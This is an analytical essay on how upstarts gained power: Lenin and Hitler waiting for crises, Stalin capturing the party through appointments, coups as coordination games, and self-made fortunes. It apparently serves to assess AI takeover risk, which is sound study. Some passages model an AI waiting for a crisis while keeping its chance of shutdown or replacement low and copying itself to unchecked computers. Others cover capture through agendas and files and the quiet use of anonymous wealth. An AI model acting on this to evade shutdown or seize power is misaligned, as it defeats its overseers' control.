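Lenin returned to Russia in November 1905 and called for an armed uprising, but by the end of 1907, ten years before he took power, he had fled abroad again. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist biographer of Lenin, writes that the party nearly disintegrated in the years after the 1905 revolution. He thinks it probably had no more members in 1910 than before 1905, though no reliable figures exist. Cliff also reports that even in 1914, the Bolshevik groups inside Russia weren't ready to adopt Lenin's position on the war.

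Ten years before he became chancellor, Hitler led a party of about 55,000 members. In November 1923 he tried to seize power in Munich, but the attempt collapsed within a day.

In both cases, the earlier date also fell during a crisis. Russia had just had a revolution, and inflation had made Germany's currency worthless. But the soldiers and police still obeyed the government. An upstart who needs a crisis to take power may therefore need an unusually deep one.

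This test is more informative than comparing Lenin with a less successful revolutionary, because a person's family, temperament and cognitive ability hardly change in ten years. But their skill and resources can change in that time. After 1923 Hitler decided to compete in elections, and by 1928 his party had about 100,000 members and a national organization that matched the electoral districts. After its poor result that year, it began to court farmers and the middle class. Some of its gains in 1930 probably came from this preparation. The loss of 2 million votes in 1932 is clearer evidence for the effect of circumstances, because the party itself had changed so little.

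The test shows that Lenin's and Hitler's abilities weren't enough, but not that they were unnecessary. To show that, we'd need to know how other people fared in the same crises.

### Crises that produced no such ruler

Most who tried to take advantage of the same crises failed. In 1917 the Socialist Revolutionaries had about four times as many members as the Bolsheviks and won far more votes in that November's election, but they didn't end up ruling Russia. Kornilov commanded the whole army and failed within days. In Germany, the Communists grew only from 54 seats in 1928 to 100 in November 1932. The German National People's Party, which shared many of the Nazis' views, fell from 73 seats to 52. The parties' doctrines and the voters they could appeal to explain some of these differences, but readiness and judgement probably explain some too.

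Many crises also pass without bringing an upstart to power. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues point out that unemployment was also very high in the United States during the Depression, and American voters didn't turn to extremists. Lawson writes that many revolutionary situations never lead to a revolution. He thinks Skocpol can't explain why Germany had no successful revolution in 1919 or 1923, when conditions were favourable. He adds that the Bolsheviks, who had a highly developed strategy, did to some extent make their own revolution.

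Barbara Geddes, whose work on labour repression showed the danger of studying only successes, made a related criticism of Skocpol. Skocpol included some failed revolutions, but Geddes thought a fairer test needed cases chosen without regard to the outcome. In Latin America, she found countries that had lost wars without having a revolution, and revolutions that happened without a lost war.

A crisis is therefore not enough by itself to bring someone to power. When no one rises during a crisis, the reason may be a lack of skill, but it may also be a loyal army, a competent government or luck. We can't tell which from a list of such crises.

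### Waiting for a crisis, recognizing one and causing one

Someone waiting for a crisis has to keep an organization alive until it comes, as Lenin did in exile and Hitler did during the prosperous years from 1925 to 1929. This requires persistence and some money more than brilliance, but a person's lifespan limits how long they can do it. Lenin died in January 1924, at 53, so if the Russian monarchy had lasted another seven years, he would have been one of the many revolutionaries who never had a chance to take power.

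Recognizing a crisis means telling a real opening from a false one. Lenin's party held back in July 1917, when the government could still recover. By September it no longer could, and Lenin pressed the party to act, though his colleagues read the same newspapers and disagreed. Hitler mistook a false opening for a real one when he attempted a coup in 1923.

Causing a crisis is much harder. The Nazis made Germany less stable by fighting in the streets and disrupting parliament, and the Bolsheviks encouraged soldiers to disobey. But neither party could have started a world war or a global depression, and a group strong enough to do so would no longer be obscure.

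### When an AI could afford to wait

If great rises need rare openings, an actor that can wait a long time with little loss has an advantage over one with a single lifetime. If a usable crisis has a 2 percent chance of occurring in a given country each year, someone with a 30-year political career there has a 45 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). An AI that could wait for 200 years would have a 98 percent chance. It might not need that long, because it could also watch many countries at once. With 20 countries, the chance of a crisis in at least one of them is about 33 percent a year, if crises are independent. These figures are upper limits on the chance of success, because an actor that sees a crisis may still fail to exploit it.

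The advantage depends on being left alone. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an opening and *h* the yearly chance that someone finds the AI and shuts it down, or simply replaces it. The chance that an opening comes first is

*p* / (*p* + *h* − *ph*).

If *p* is 2 percent in a single country, this probability is 67 percent when *h* is 1 percent, 9 percent when *h* is 20 percent, and 4 percent when *h* is 50 percent. The AI would have to keep *h* below about 2.5 percent to do better than the person with a 30-year career.

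AI companies often replace their models within a year or two, so a model that stays under its developer's control is closer to the 50 percent case. It could wait longer if its successors shared its aims, or if it had copied itself to computers nobody was checking. Storing a copy costs almost nothing, but something must be running to watch for a crisis, and a running copy needs computers and money.

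Lenin's rivals were no more intelligent in 1917 than in 1907, but an AI that waited ten years for a crisis would probably face much more capable AI systems, some of them working for the incumbents. It would therefore have a reason to act early, even without a crisis.

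## Taking over an organization from inside

Stalin needed the collapse of 1917 to get anywhere near power, but he didn't need another collapse to become dictator. He did it during the 1920s, mostly in committee meetings, within a party that already ruled the country. This is capture from inside: gaining control of an existing organization through its own posts, rules and appointments. It usually depends on some of these levers:

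- Appointments: someone who fills posts can promote allies and move opponents far away.
- Agendas: someone who prepares meetings can choose which questions come up, and in what order.
- Files: someone who keeps the records knows what everyone has done, and can decide who sees a document.
- Money: someone who approves payments can make other people's work easy or impossible.
- Access: someone close to the person in charge can influence decisions and keep rivals out.

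### The General Secretary

Stalin was the son of a cobbler and a washerwoman in Georgia. The historian Stephen Kotkin says in *Stalin/Putin* (Open Society Foundations, 2015), a transcribed talk, that Stalin's only legal job before the revolution was recording the temperature at an observatory. He spent almost 17 years in the revolutionary underground, in prison and in exile. *Stalin* (Hoover, 2025), a set of extracts from Kotkin's biography, describes him arriving in Petrograd in March 1917 with felt boots and a typewriter. After the Bolsheviks took power, he was one of only two people allowed into Lenin's private apartment at headquarters.

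In April 1922 Stalin became General Secretary of the party. Lenin, who had chosen him, had a severe stroke the following month. The job sounded dull. Boris Souvarine, a French writer and early biographer of Stalin, lists a party secretary's duties as handling mail, filing documents, sending circulars and supervising staff. But the party now had around half a million members, and someone had to decide who would run its local branches.

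The American historian Robert Daniels called the usual explanation of Stalin's rise a "circular flow of power". Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, describes how it is supposed to have worked. Stalin appointed local party secretaries and gave them security in their jobs. The secretaries influenced the choice of delegates to the party congress and voted for Stalin's side there. The congress elected the Central Committee, which elected the party's top bodies and kept Stalin as General Secretary, so he could appoint more secretaries.

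Even a slight bias in appointments can produce a majority this way. Suppose half of the secretaries favour Stalin at first. Each year his office replaces a fifth of them at random, and 70 percent of the new ones favour him. After three years, about 60 percent of the secretaries favour him. If each of them brings a delegation that votes as a bloc, Stalin's side has a comfortable majority at the congress.

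### Lenin's warning

In December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin, who was very ill, dictated notes about the party's leaders, later known as his Testament. In Fordham University's translation, he writes that Stalin "has unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and may not always use it carefully enough. In a later note, Lenin called Stalin too rude and asked the party to find a way to remove him as General Secretary.

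Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev were in the best position to remove Stalin. They had worked closely with Lenin for years, although they had cast the two votes against the uprising in October 1917. Zinoviev knew by the summer of 1923 that Lenin had apparently asked for Stalin's removal, but he didn't press for it. Kotkin, in a passage that Hoover quotes, calls this arguably the most consequential action or inaction by a top leader after Lenin fell ill.

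Lenin died in January 1924. According to the introduction to *Lenin's Testament* (Lenin, 1922), the Central Committee heard Lenin's notes that May, but Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev had them suppressed at the party congress. Most Soviet citizens learned nothing of the notes until after Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after Stalin's death, told a later congress about them in 1956.

Zinoviev and Kamenev protected Stalin mainly because they were more afraid of Trotsky, who had led the Red Army to victory in the civil war and was far more famous. They needed Stalin's help to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. Lenin's notes also embarrassed them by mentioning their opposition to the October uprising. Trotsky didn't press for Stalin's removal either.

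Historians disagree about whether Lenin dictated all of this. David-Fox (2016), in *The Leader and the System*, reports that Kotkin suspects Lenin's wife and secretaries of concocting parts of it. Oleg Khlevniuk, another Stalin biographer, has no doubt that Lenin turned against Stalin, and points out that no leading Bolshevik disputed the notes in the 1920s. For Stalin's rise, it matters more that the other leaders believed the warning was genuine and still kept him in his post.

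### Three rounds of allies

Stalin defeated his rivals one group at a time, with help from people he defeated later.

| Period | Main allies | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–25 | Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin | Trotsky | Trotsky lost command of the army |
| 1925–27 | Bukharin and Rykov | Zinoviev and Kamenev, later joined by Trotsky | The party expelled all three |
| 1928–29 | Molotov and most of the Central Committee | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | They publicly admitted their "errors" |

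Stalin also changed his policies. History Today's *Stalin and the Communist Party in the 1920s* describes how he defended concessions to the peasants while Zinoviev and Trotsky attacked them. After defeating those two, he adopted much of their programme and used it against Bukharin.

Stalin's rivals understood the power of appointments and used it themselves. According to Trotsky's account, reproduced in Maximum Red's *Chapter 12* (2005), Zinoviev had complete control of the Leningrad party and Kamenev had control of Moscow's. Stalin, as General Secretary, controlled most other branches. By 1925 a new Moscow secretary, Nikolai Uglanov, had brought that branch over to Stalin. At the congress that December, Stalin's side won the main vote by 559 to 65, and the minority came almost entirely from Leningrad. Stalin then sent his own people to Leningrad, where Sergei Kirov took over the branch,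 and within weeks its members were voting against Zinoviev.

Nearly every delegate from Leningrad voted one way, and hardly anyone from elsewhere joined them. Local party machines are a much more likely explanation for that split than arguments alone.

### Did the post make the dictator?

James Harris, who has worked in the party archives, thinks historians have exaggerated the power of appointments. In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (2017), he finds very little evidence that Stalin's office chose people for their loyalty to him. The office could barely cope with the growth of the party, and its own records describe it as assigning officials "completely blindly".

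Harris argues that local secretaries had reasons of their own to support the leadership. In late 1923 Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and that the centre stop assigning officials. Many local branches were paralysed by feuds and short of people who could run an office, so secretaries expected elections to make things worse. Trotsky had also missed many meetings that year through illness, and then publicly attacked compromise policies he had just agreed on with his colleagues. When Stalin and the rest of the leadership called for unity, the secretaries were glad to agree.

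Both explanations can be partly true. A secretary whom Moscow had assigned without knowing him still owed Moscow his job, and might lose it if party members could vote. So Stalin didn't need to know much about his appointees to gain their support against Trotsky. A slight bias, like the one in the example above, might also leave few traces in the archives. But if Harris is right, the secretaries were supporting a policy and a leadership group in 1923, and Stalin still had to make sure he ended up leading that group.

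Kotkin gives more weight to the post itself. He writes that Stalin "was handed the possibility of a personal dictatorship" and began to bring it about just by doing his job, but he rejects the idea that Stalin was a mediocrity. In The American Interest's *Stalin* (2017), he says that someone might get into power by accident, but "you don't stay in power by accident". In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, he mentions the luck of Lenin's stroke but also credits Stalin with "uncommon skill" in building the dictatorship.

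Comparing Stalin with earlier party secretaries can help separate the effect of the post from the effect of his skill. Nikolai Krestinsky ran the party's office from 1919 to 1921 and, like Stalin, sat on the Politburo, the party's top committee. He lost both positions after siding with Trotsky against Lenin in a dispute about trade unions. So the post wasn't enough to make its holder a dictator. But Lenin was healthy then, and the party and its staff were smaller, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Stalin's skill.

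Stalin is a mixed case for premise 2 of the argument from upstarts, which says that upstarts owe much of their success to their own abilities. He judged people well, worked hard and knew when to change sides. But almost everyone thought Trotsky was more brilliant, and Trotsky lost. Kotkin attributes the loss partly to Trotsky's condescension, which united his enemies. Trotsky recalled that he avoided his colleagues' parties because they bored him, and that conversations often stopped when he came in.

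### A party that needed its speaker and an emperor who trusted his groom

Hitler took over a much smaller organization differently, by resigning and setting terms for his return. By July 1921 the German Workers' Party had been renamed the National Socialist German Workers' Party and had about 3,000 members. While Hitler was away in Berlin, its leaders discussed merging with other nationalist groups. He resigned, then offered to come back if they made him chairman with dictatorial powers. The committee gave in within days. At a meeting later that month, only one of more than 500 members voted against him.

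Hitler's threat worked because the party couldn't easily replace its best speaker. This kind of leverage depends more directly on talent than Stalin's did, and it doesn't require a powerful post. But an organization that depends so much on one recent recruit is probably small. Hitler had gained complete control of a minor Bavarian party, and he didn't become chancellor until more than eleven years later.

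Basil I rose mainly through his access to the emperor. He came to Constantinople from a peasant family and found work as a groom for a relative of the imperial house. The young emperor Michael III noticed him, supposedly because he could tame a horse that nobody else could control, and took him into his own service. Basil became the chamberlain who slept near the emperor's bedroom, and he married the emperor's mistress. In April 866 he killed Bardas, the emperor's uncle, who had been running the government. Michael made him co-emperor the next month. In September 867 Basil and his friends murdered Michael after a drunken dinner, which left Basil as sole ruler.

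Many of the personal details come from a biography commissioned by Basil's grandson, so the story of the horse may be a flattering invention. The main steps of his rise are better established. Basil never commanded a rebel army or had a large following. He got into the household through his strength and charm, and gained nearly everything else because one man trusted him.

### Coups as coordination games

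Officers who plan a coup usually control only a small part of the army, yet the rest often follows them. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that this happens because a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, rather than a battle or a kind of election among soldiers. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and be on the winning side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

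Suppose that being on the winning side costs an officer nothing, joining a coup that fails costs 5, and resisting one that succeeds costs 3. If *p* is the probability that the coup will succeed, the officer does better by joining when

5 × (1 − *p*) < 3*p*,

which means when *p* is above 62.5 percent. If every officer puts *p* at 60 percent, nobody joins and the coup fails. If a broadcast raises everyone's estimate to 65 percent, they all join and it succeeds. Their opinions of the government needn't have changed at all.

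Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. The Kellogg Institute quotes Singh's advice to say "We've already won" instead of asking for support. Plotters also try to seize a radio or television station early. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that an officer who hears a broadcast knows that the other officers have heard it too. A message on social media spreads more slowly, and nobody can be sure who has seen it.

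A few people can move an army this way, but they generally need a position inside it, because rank makes a claim of victory more believable. A general can call other commanders and tell them the high command agrees, which helps explain why coups by political insiders succeed so much more often than those by outsiders. When the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called for an uprising in April 2019, he appeared with low-ranking soldiers behind him. Singh thought this was unconvincing without a senior officer at his side, and the uprising failed.

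*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which influence on a coup comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people without any of these add nothing. This is an assumption rather than a finding, and events in Turkey suggest that it is too strong, at least for crowds defending a government. In July 2016, plotters there seized a television station and announced that they had taken over. But President Erdogan had escaped, and he spoke to the public through a phone held up to a television camera. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks and helped defeat the coup.

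In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach uses Turkey to argue that a single broadcast is much less effective now that people have many other sources of news. He also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler held posts that let them send orders to the army, and they assured their colleagues that the army supported them. Few believed them once it was clear that Hitler had survived their bomb. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so his conclusions may fit some armies better than others.

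In April 1967 a lieutenant with about 120 men tried and failed to bluff his way to power in Ghana by seizing the radio station in Accra and announcing a new government. Singh thinks he nearly succeeded because senior officers were too unsure of what was happening to resist. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than the announcement.

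### What the levers reward

Stalin, Basil and successful coup plotters took over power that other people had built. Stalin didn't have to recruit half a million party members or win the civil war by himself, and Basil didn't have to conquer an empire. Taking over an organization from inside therefore requires far fewer resources than building a rival one. But it yields only what the organization already has, and the Nazi Party was still small when Hitler took control of it in 1921.

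Intellect probably helps most in setting agendas. Imagine a committee of three people choosing between plans A, B and C. From best to worst, the first member ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A secretary who wants A can hold the vote between B and C first. B wins, then loses to A. By changing the order, the secretary could get B or C chosen instead, as long as the members vote sincerely and don't notice the trick. Intellect also helps with files, since someone has to read them and remember what matters. AI systems already prepare and summarize documents inside many organizations, so they may get some influence of this kind without seeking it.

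Access depends mostly on trust, which takes time to earn. Stalin had done difficult jobs for Lenin for years before he became General Secretary, and Basil spent about a decade in Michael's service. Cleverness can even make trust harder to earn if other people feel threatened or despised as a result. Zinoviev and Kamenev shielded Stalin partly because he seemed less dangerous than Trotsky.

The power to appoint people, approve payments or command troops comes only with a post. An outsider can persuade, bribe or deceive someone who has that power, but can't use it directly. Trotsky was a far better writer and speaker than Stalin, but he had no authority to replace provincial secretaries.

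## Where self-made fortunes come from

Stalin could appoint and dismiss people only because he held a party post. A company's owner can do much the same without a committee's approval, and some people who inherited nothing have come to own very large companies. Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires in March, and business writers describe most of them as self-made. How many rose from obscurity depends on what "self-made" means.

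### From no inheritance to no help

South (2026), in *Only 8% of Billionaires Fully Inherited Their Money*, reports 2025 figures from Altrata, a firm that keeps data on rich people. Only 8 percent of the world's billionaires had inherited their whole fortune, while 30 percent had enlarged an inheritance and 62 percent had created their own.

*The Forbes 400 Self-Made Score* (Ponciano, 2020) explains how Forbes scores each of the 400 richest Americans from 1 to 10, counting those with a 6 or more as self-made. But a 6 can go to a hired manager such as Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft but didn't found it, and a 7 goes to founders who had a head start from wealthy parents. Jeff Bezos, whose parents put about $245,000 into Amazon in 1995, has an 8, the score for a middle-class or upper-middle-class background. Only people who grew up poor and overcame serious obstacles get a 10. In 2020, 278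 of the 400 counted as self-made, but only 33 had a 10. The self-made share was 71 percent in 2025 (Catenaa, *In Forbes 400 2025 US Billionaires Hit Record $6.6 Trillion*, 2025), about the same as in 2020.

Kaplan and Rauh's economics paper *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth Among the Richest Americans, 1982-2012* examines the family backgrounds of everyone on four of the Forbes lists. Between 1982 and 2011, the share who were the first generation of their family in the business rose from 40 to 69 percent. The share who grew up wealthy fell from 60 to 32 percent, but the share who grew up with little or no wealth stayed at about 20 percent. The share that grew was of people with an upper-middle-class upbringing, such as the children of lawyers, factory owners and psychiatrists.

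| Meaning of "self-made" | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't inherit the whole fortune (South) | Billionaires worldwide, 2025 | 92% |
| Created their own fortune (South) | Billionaires worldwide, 2025 | 62% |
| Forbes score of 6 or more (Catenaa) | 400 richest Americans, 2025 | 71% |
| Didn't grow up wealthy (Kaplan and Rauh) | 400 richest Americans, 2011 | 68% |
| Grew up with little or no wealth (Kaplan and Rauh) | 400 richest Americans, 2011 | About 20% |
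| Grew up poor and overcame serious obstacles (Ponciano) | 400 richest Americans, 2020 | 8% |

If "self-made" means having had no help, no fortune is self-made, because every founder of a large company had employees and customers, and nearly all had investors or lenders.

One in five is a low share for people from poor families, since far more than one in five Americans grow up without wealth. If 1 percent grow up wealthy, 19 percent with some wealth and 80 percent with little or none, someone from the middle group would have been about ten times as likely to reach the 2011 list as someone from the poorest group.

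Backgrounds also vary between countries. Caroline Freund and Sarah Oliver (2016), in *The Origins of the Superrich*, classified the world's billionaires by the source of their money. According to ProMarket, they found that self-made people held nearly 70 percent of billionaire wealth in 2014. About half of European billionaires had inherited their fortunes, as had a little less than a third of American ones. Almost none had in China, but The Christian Science Monitor's *How extreme wealth is changing around the world* (2016) notes that a few decades earlier there was hardly any private wealth there to inherit. A high self-made share can therefore result from a country's history, so it doesn't show that talent counts for more there.

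Economics from the Top Down's *Billionaires Are So Predictable* (2023) goes further and argues that becoming a billionaire takes a rich and unequal enough society, but no rare genius. The article shows that the number of billionaires in a country can be predicted from its wealth and inequality, without knowing anything about their characters. But this explains how many people become billionaires and not which people do, just as Plekhanov's argument about Napoleon explained why a general would rule France but not which general.

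### The poor boys in the history books

*American Historians and the Business Elite* (1949), by the historian William Miller, traced the families of 190 men who headed the largest American companies between 1901 and 1910. Only about 3 percent had been poor immigrants or poor farm boys. Americans once believed that poor boys had built the country's great industrial companies, and Miller remarked that history books made such boys seem more common than they were.

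Frances Gregory and Irene Neu did the same for Carnegie's generation in *The American Industrial Elite in the 1870s* (1952), which covered 303 leaders of textile, steel and railroad companies. About half were the sons of businessmen, and fewer than one in ten were the sons of workers. The typical leader had stayed in school until about 18, which was unusual at the time.

Poor men did better in smaller businesses. Herbert Gutman studied the men who made locomotives, machinery and tools in Paterson, New Jersey, between 1830 and 1880, and found that most of the successful ones had started as workers or apprentices. Good mechanics fairly often came to own local factories but seldom headed railroads. Today, too, people with between 30 million and a billion dollars are 13 percentage points more likely to be self-made than billionaires are, according to Altrata data reported by South. Korom and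 Lutter (2017) found that heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the Forbes list from year to year, other things being equal, which may be one reason for the difference.

These studies show that ability without family advantages rarely took anyone to the top of a large company. The businessmen's sons who got there may have had ability too, since most businessmen's sons never headed a railroad.

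### Carnegie and his patron

Andrew Carnegie was an exception, and Forbes' *Top 10 Greatest Living Self-Made Americans* (2026) still names him as a hero of the self-made ideal. His father was a Scottish handloom weaver who lost his living to steam-powered looms and took the family to Pennsylvania in 1848. Carnegie worked in a cotton mill, then became a telegraph messenger in Pittsburgh and learned to understand messages by ear, which few operators could do. This skill caught the attention of Thomas Scott, a manager at the Pennsylvania Railroad, who hired him in 1853 as a clerk and telegrapher. When the railroad promoted Scott six years later, Carnegie, then 24, took over his old job as head of the western division.

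Scott also introduced Carnegie to investing. In 1856 he told Carnegie about ten shares for sale in Adams Express, a parcel company that depended on the railroad's business, and apparently lent him the money to buy them. Carnegie then got an eighth of a company that supplied sleeping cars to the railroad. He borrowed the first payment from a bank and paid the rest out of his dividends. By 1863 his income was more than $40,000 a year, of which only $2,400 was salary. He made much of the rest from companies that did business with his employer, often with Scott as a partner.

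Carnegie later used the same connections in manufacturing. Scott and the railroad's president, J. Edgar Thomson, owned shares in Carnegie's bridge company, and the railroad bought its bridges. In 1875 Carnegie and his partners opened a steel mill and named it after Thomson. Congress had put a duty of 28 dollars a ton on imported steel rails when American rails sold for about 68 dollars a ton.

The duty protected every American mill, though, so it can't explain why Carnegie's grew faster than the others. He tracked the cost of each step of production, scrapped machinery as soon as something better was available, and built during slumps, when materials and labour were cheap. By 1898 the price of rails had fallen to about 18 dollars, and his company was still making large profits. Carnegie needed a patron to get his first capital, but the patron wasn't responsible for how cheaply he made steel.

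### Gates and the IBM contract

Bill Gates had much more to start with. Kaplan and Rauh put Gates among those who grew up with some wealth because his father had co-founded a successful law firm. In 1968, when Gates was 13, the mothers' club at his private school in Seattle spent the money from a rummage sale on a terminal connected to a distant computer. A local company then let Gates and his friends use its computer in return for finding bugs in the software. Very few teenagers in the world had this kind of access to a computer.

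When the Altair, the first popular home computer, appeared in 1975, Gates had been programming for seven years. He and his schoolfriend Paul Allen wrote a version of the programming language BASIC for it, using a computer at Harvard, where Gates was a student. They founded Microsoft to sell their version. Gates could leave Harvard without much risk, because his family would have supported him if the company had failed.

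Bill Gates's great fortune came from a contract with IBM, then the world's largest computer company. In 1980 IBM wanted to launch a personal computer within about a year and needed an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer's other programs. Microsoft didn't have one, so Gates sent IBM to Gary Kildall, who had written the leading system for small computers. Kildall and IBM didn't reach an agreement. Microsoft then bought a similar system from another Seattle company for about $75,000, adapted it and licensed it to IBM.

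The terms of the licence mattered more than the price, because Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers. Dozens of them copied IBM's machine, and almost all needed Microsoft's software. Gates was a billionaire by 1987, at 31.

Bill Gates's mother sat on the board of a national charity with John Opel, who became IBM's chief executive in 1981, and Opel reportedly recognized the family name. But IBM's engineers had already approached Microsoft because of its programming languages, so the connection probably wasn't decisive.

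Kildall was at least as good a programmer as Gates. He had a doctorate in computer science and had written the operating system that Microsoft's product imitated. Gates had better commercial judgement, since he saw the value of the right to sell to IBM's competitors, but that judgement would have earned him far less if Kildall had signed with IBM.

### Khodorkovsky and the Russian state

Mikhail Khodorkovsky also counts as self-made under most definitions, since his parents were Soviet engineers with no fortune to leave him. But he owed much more to the state than Carnegie or Gates did. Freund and Oliver separate self-made people who got rich through political connections or natural resources from the rest of the self-made, and The Christian Science Monitor reports that such fortunes dominate in Russia.

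Khodorkovsky was a Communist youth league official at a chemical institute in Moscow when the Soviet government began letting the league run small businesses. From 1987 he traded imported computers and made money by turning state companies' accounting credits, which they couldn't spend freely, into cash. He used the profits to found a bank, Menatep, which soon handled government money.

In 1995 the Russian government was short of cash and borrowed from a few banks, with shares in state companies as security. If the government didn't repay, the banks could sell the shares, and they mostly sold them to companies they controlled. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, organized the sale of Yukos, one of the largest oil companies, and a firm linked to it won. A rival group of banks had said it would pay more, but the organizers disqualified it. Khodorkovsky's group got 78 percent of Yukos for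 about $309 million, and within two years the stock market valued the company at several billion.

The arrangement also gave the new owners a reason to keep President Boris Yeltsin in office. His Communist opponent in the 1996 election might have taken the companies back, so the bankers paid for much of Yeltsin's campaign and supported him on the television channels they controlled.

Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, found that 22 business groups controlled about two fifths of the sales and jobs in the industries they studied. They also found that these oligarchs ran their companies better than other private Russian owners did, but not better than foreign owners. Yukos is an example. Its output rose by more than half between 1999 and 2003, after Khodorkovsky brought in Western engineers and managers. This is evidence that he was a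 capable manager, but it doesn't explain how he got the company, which he already owned by then.

### What money couldn't buy

By 2003 Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. He gave money to opposition parties, and in February he complained about official corruption to President Vladimir Putin at a televised meeting. In October armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. The government charged him with fraud and tax evasion and demanded more than 20 billion dollars in back taxes from his oil company, Yukos. It auctioned the company's main oil fields to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison, until Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

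Khodorkovsky's money had given him newspapers, lawyers, members of parliament and friends abroad, but Putin controlled the police, the courts and the tax office. Khodorkovsky was also an easier target because few Russians thought he deserved to keep Yukos, given how he had acquired it. His fortune depended on the state recognizing his ownership of the shares, and he lost it when the state stopped protecting that ownership.

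Some magnates turn money into power. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's three largest private television channels, announced a new party in January 1994 and was prime minister by May. He advertised the party on his channels and used his company's salesmen to organize it. But he also needed millions of votes and the opening left by corruption trials, which had just destroyed Italy's main governing parties.

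The richest person is rarely the most powerful, even where wealth and power overlap. Forbes put President Donald Trump's fortune at $6.5 billion in March 2026, which made him the 645th richest person in the world. Elon Musk, the richest, had about 130 times as much.

### Nakamoto, who needed almost nobody

Most of these cases support the doubt that ability alone can take someone far. Carnegie had help from Scott, Gates from his school and IBM, and Khodorkovsky from the youth league. The success of Satoshi Nakamoto, the designer of Bitcoin, is much harder to explain this way. Nobody knows who Nakamoto was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several, so reputation, charm and family connections can't have helped. Nakamoto sent a nine-page paper to a cryptography mailing list in October 2008, released working software the following January, and dealt with everyone in writing. A program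 that produced the same text and code would presumably have had the same success.

Nakamoto's fortune came from mining bitcoins early, with few competitors in 2009. Miners' computers raced to solve a mathematical puzzle, and about every ten minutes the software issued 50 new bitcoins to the winner, or about 7,200 a day. The computer scientist Sergio Demian Lerner later identified a pattern in the early records that suggests a single miner, probably Nakamoto, collected about 1.1 million bitcoins. At 100,000 dollars each, a price bitcoin first reached in December 2024, they would be worth 110 billion dollars.

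Other people supplied nearly all of that value. In May 2010 a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas that cost about $41. At that rate, all of Nakamoto's bitcoins were worth about $4,500. They became a fortune only because volunteers improved the software, companies opened exchanges, miners bought millions of machines and investors put in their savings. Nakamoto had stopped posting in public by the end of 2010, before most of this happened.

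Nakamoto's paper also came at a good time, weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when many people had lost faith in banks. The computer engineer Wei Dai had published a similar idea ten years earlier, but nobody built it. DigiCash, an electronic money company founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, went bankrupt in 1998. Thousands of later digital currencies have become worthless. Anyone who uses Nakamoto as an example should count these failures too.

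Nakamoto's bitcoins appear largely unspent, so we can't tell how much power such a fortune would bring. The owner may be dead, may have lost the secret keys needed to spend the coins, or may not want the attention. The holding is more than 5 percent of all the bitcoins that will ever exist, so selling it quickly would lower the price. Bitcoin's records are also public, so many people would notice the first large payment, and most exchanges ask customers for identification. But a patient owner could have sold small amounts for years, or paid people directly in bitcoin.

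Nakamoto still refutes the claim that nobody could create a great fortune by writing alone, without money, a known identity or a face.

### What recurs, and where skill shows

| | Capital from others | What they owned | New market | Early position | Best evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | Loans from Scott and a bank | Shares in the railroad's suppliers, then steel mills | Steel rails | One of the first large American steel mills | Low costs |
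| Gates | Very little | Microsoft shares and the rights to its software | Personal computers | Supplier of IBM's first PC | Early programming and the terms of the IBM licence |
| Khodorkovsky | Government money in his bank | Yukos shares | Privatized state companies | A private bank before the Soviet Union ended | Building the bank, then raising Yukos's output |
| Nakamoto | None at first, then buyers' savings | Bitcoins | Digital currency | The first miner | The design and the code |

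All four entered a new or newly opened market early, and many recent fortunes began the same way. Καραγεώργου (2026), in *Forbes 400*, a Greek report on that year's list, counts 34 newcomers. The richest is Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with about $25.5 billion. Six co-founders of Anthropic have about $15.5 billion each. But the newcomers also include the founder of WeatherTech, which makes car mats, so a new industry isn't necessary.

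All four also owned something whose value other people could increase. South reports that concentrated stakes in companies make up 73 percent of the average billionaire's portfolio. *The Self-Made Billionaire Is Real* (Bryant, 2026) gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, whose 13 percent of a company worth 1.51 trillion dollars is worth almost 200 billion. Someone who saved a salary of a million dollars a year would need almost 200,000 years to match that. Carnegie, Gates and Khodorkovsky relied on courts and governments for their ownership, while Nakamoto's depended only on knowing the secret keys and is the only kind in the table that a state couldn't cancel by changing its records.

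Fewer of these fortunes depended on other people's money. Carnegie and Khodorkovsky needed it to buy their first large assets, but Gates and Nakamoto made products that required little more than their own time and access to a computer. Ability can therefore replace starting capital most easily in software.

The two programmers, Gates and Nakamoto, also provide the best support for Premise 2 of the argument from upstarts, that upstarts' own abilities explain much of their success. Both had to write something good before anyone paid attention to them. Carnegie's skill with the telegraph won him a patron, but the strongest evidence of his ability, and of Khodorkovsky's, comes from after they became rich.

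## How long rises took and when they could have been stopped

Premise 5 of the argument from upstarts is that those able to stop an AI would not do so in time, so it matters how much time the opponents of human upstarts had and how they used it. Putin could still ruin Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003, when Khodorkovsky was already the richest man in Russia, but few incumbents can safely wait that long.

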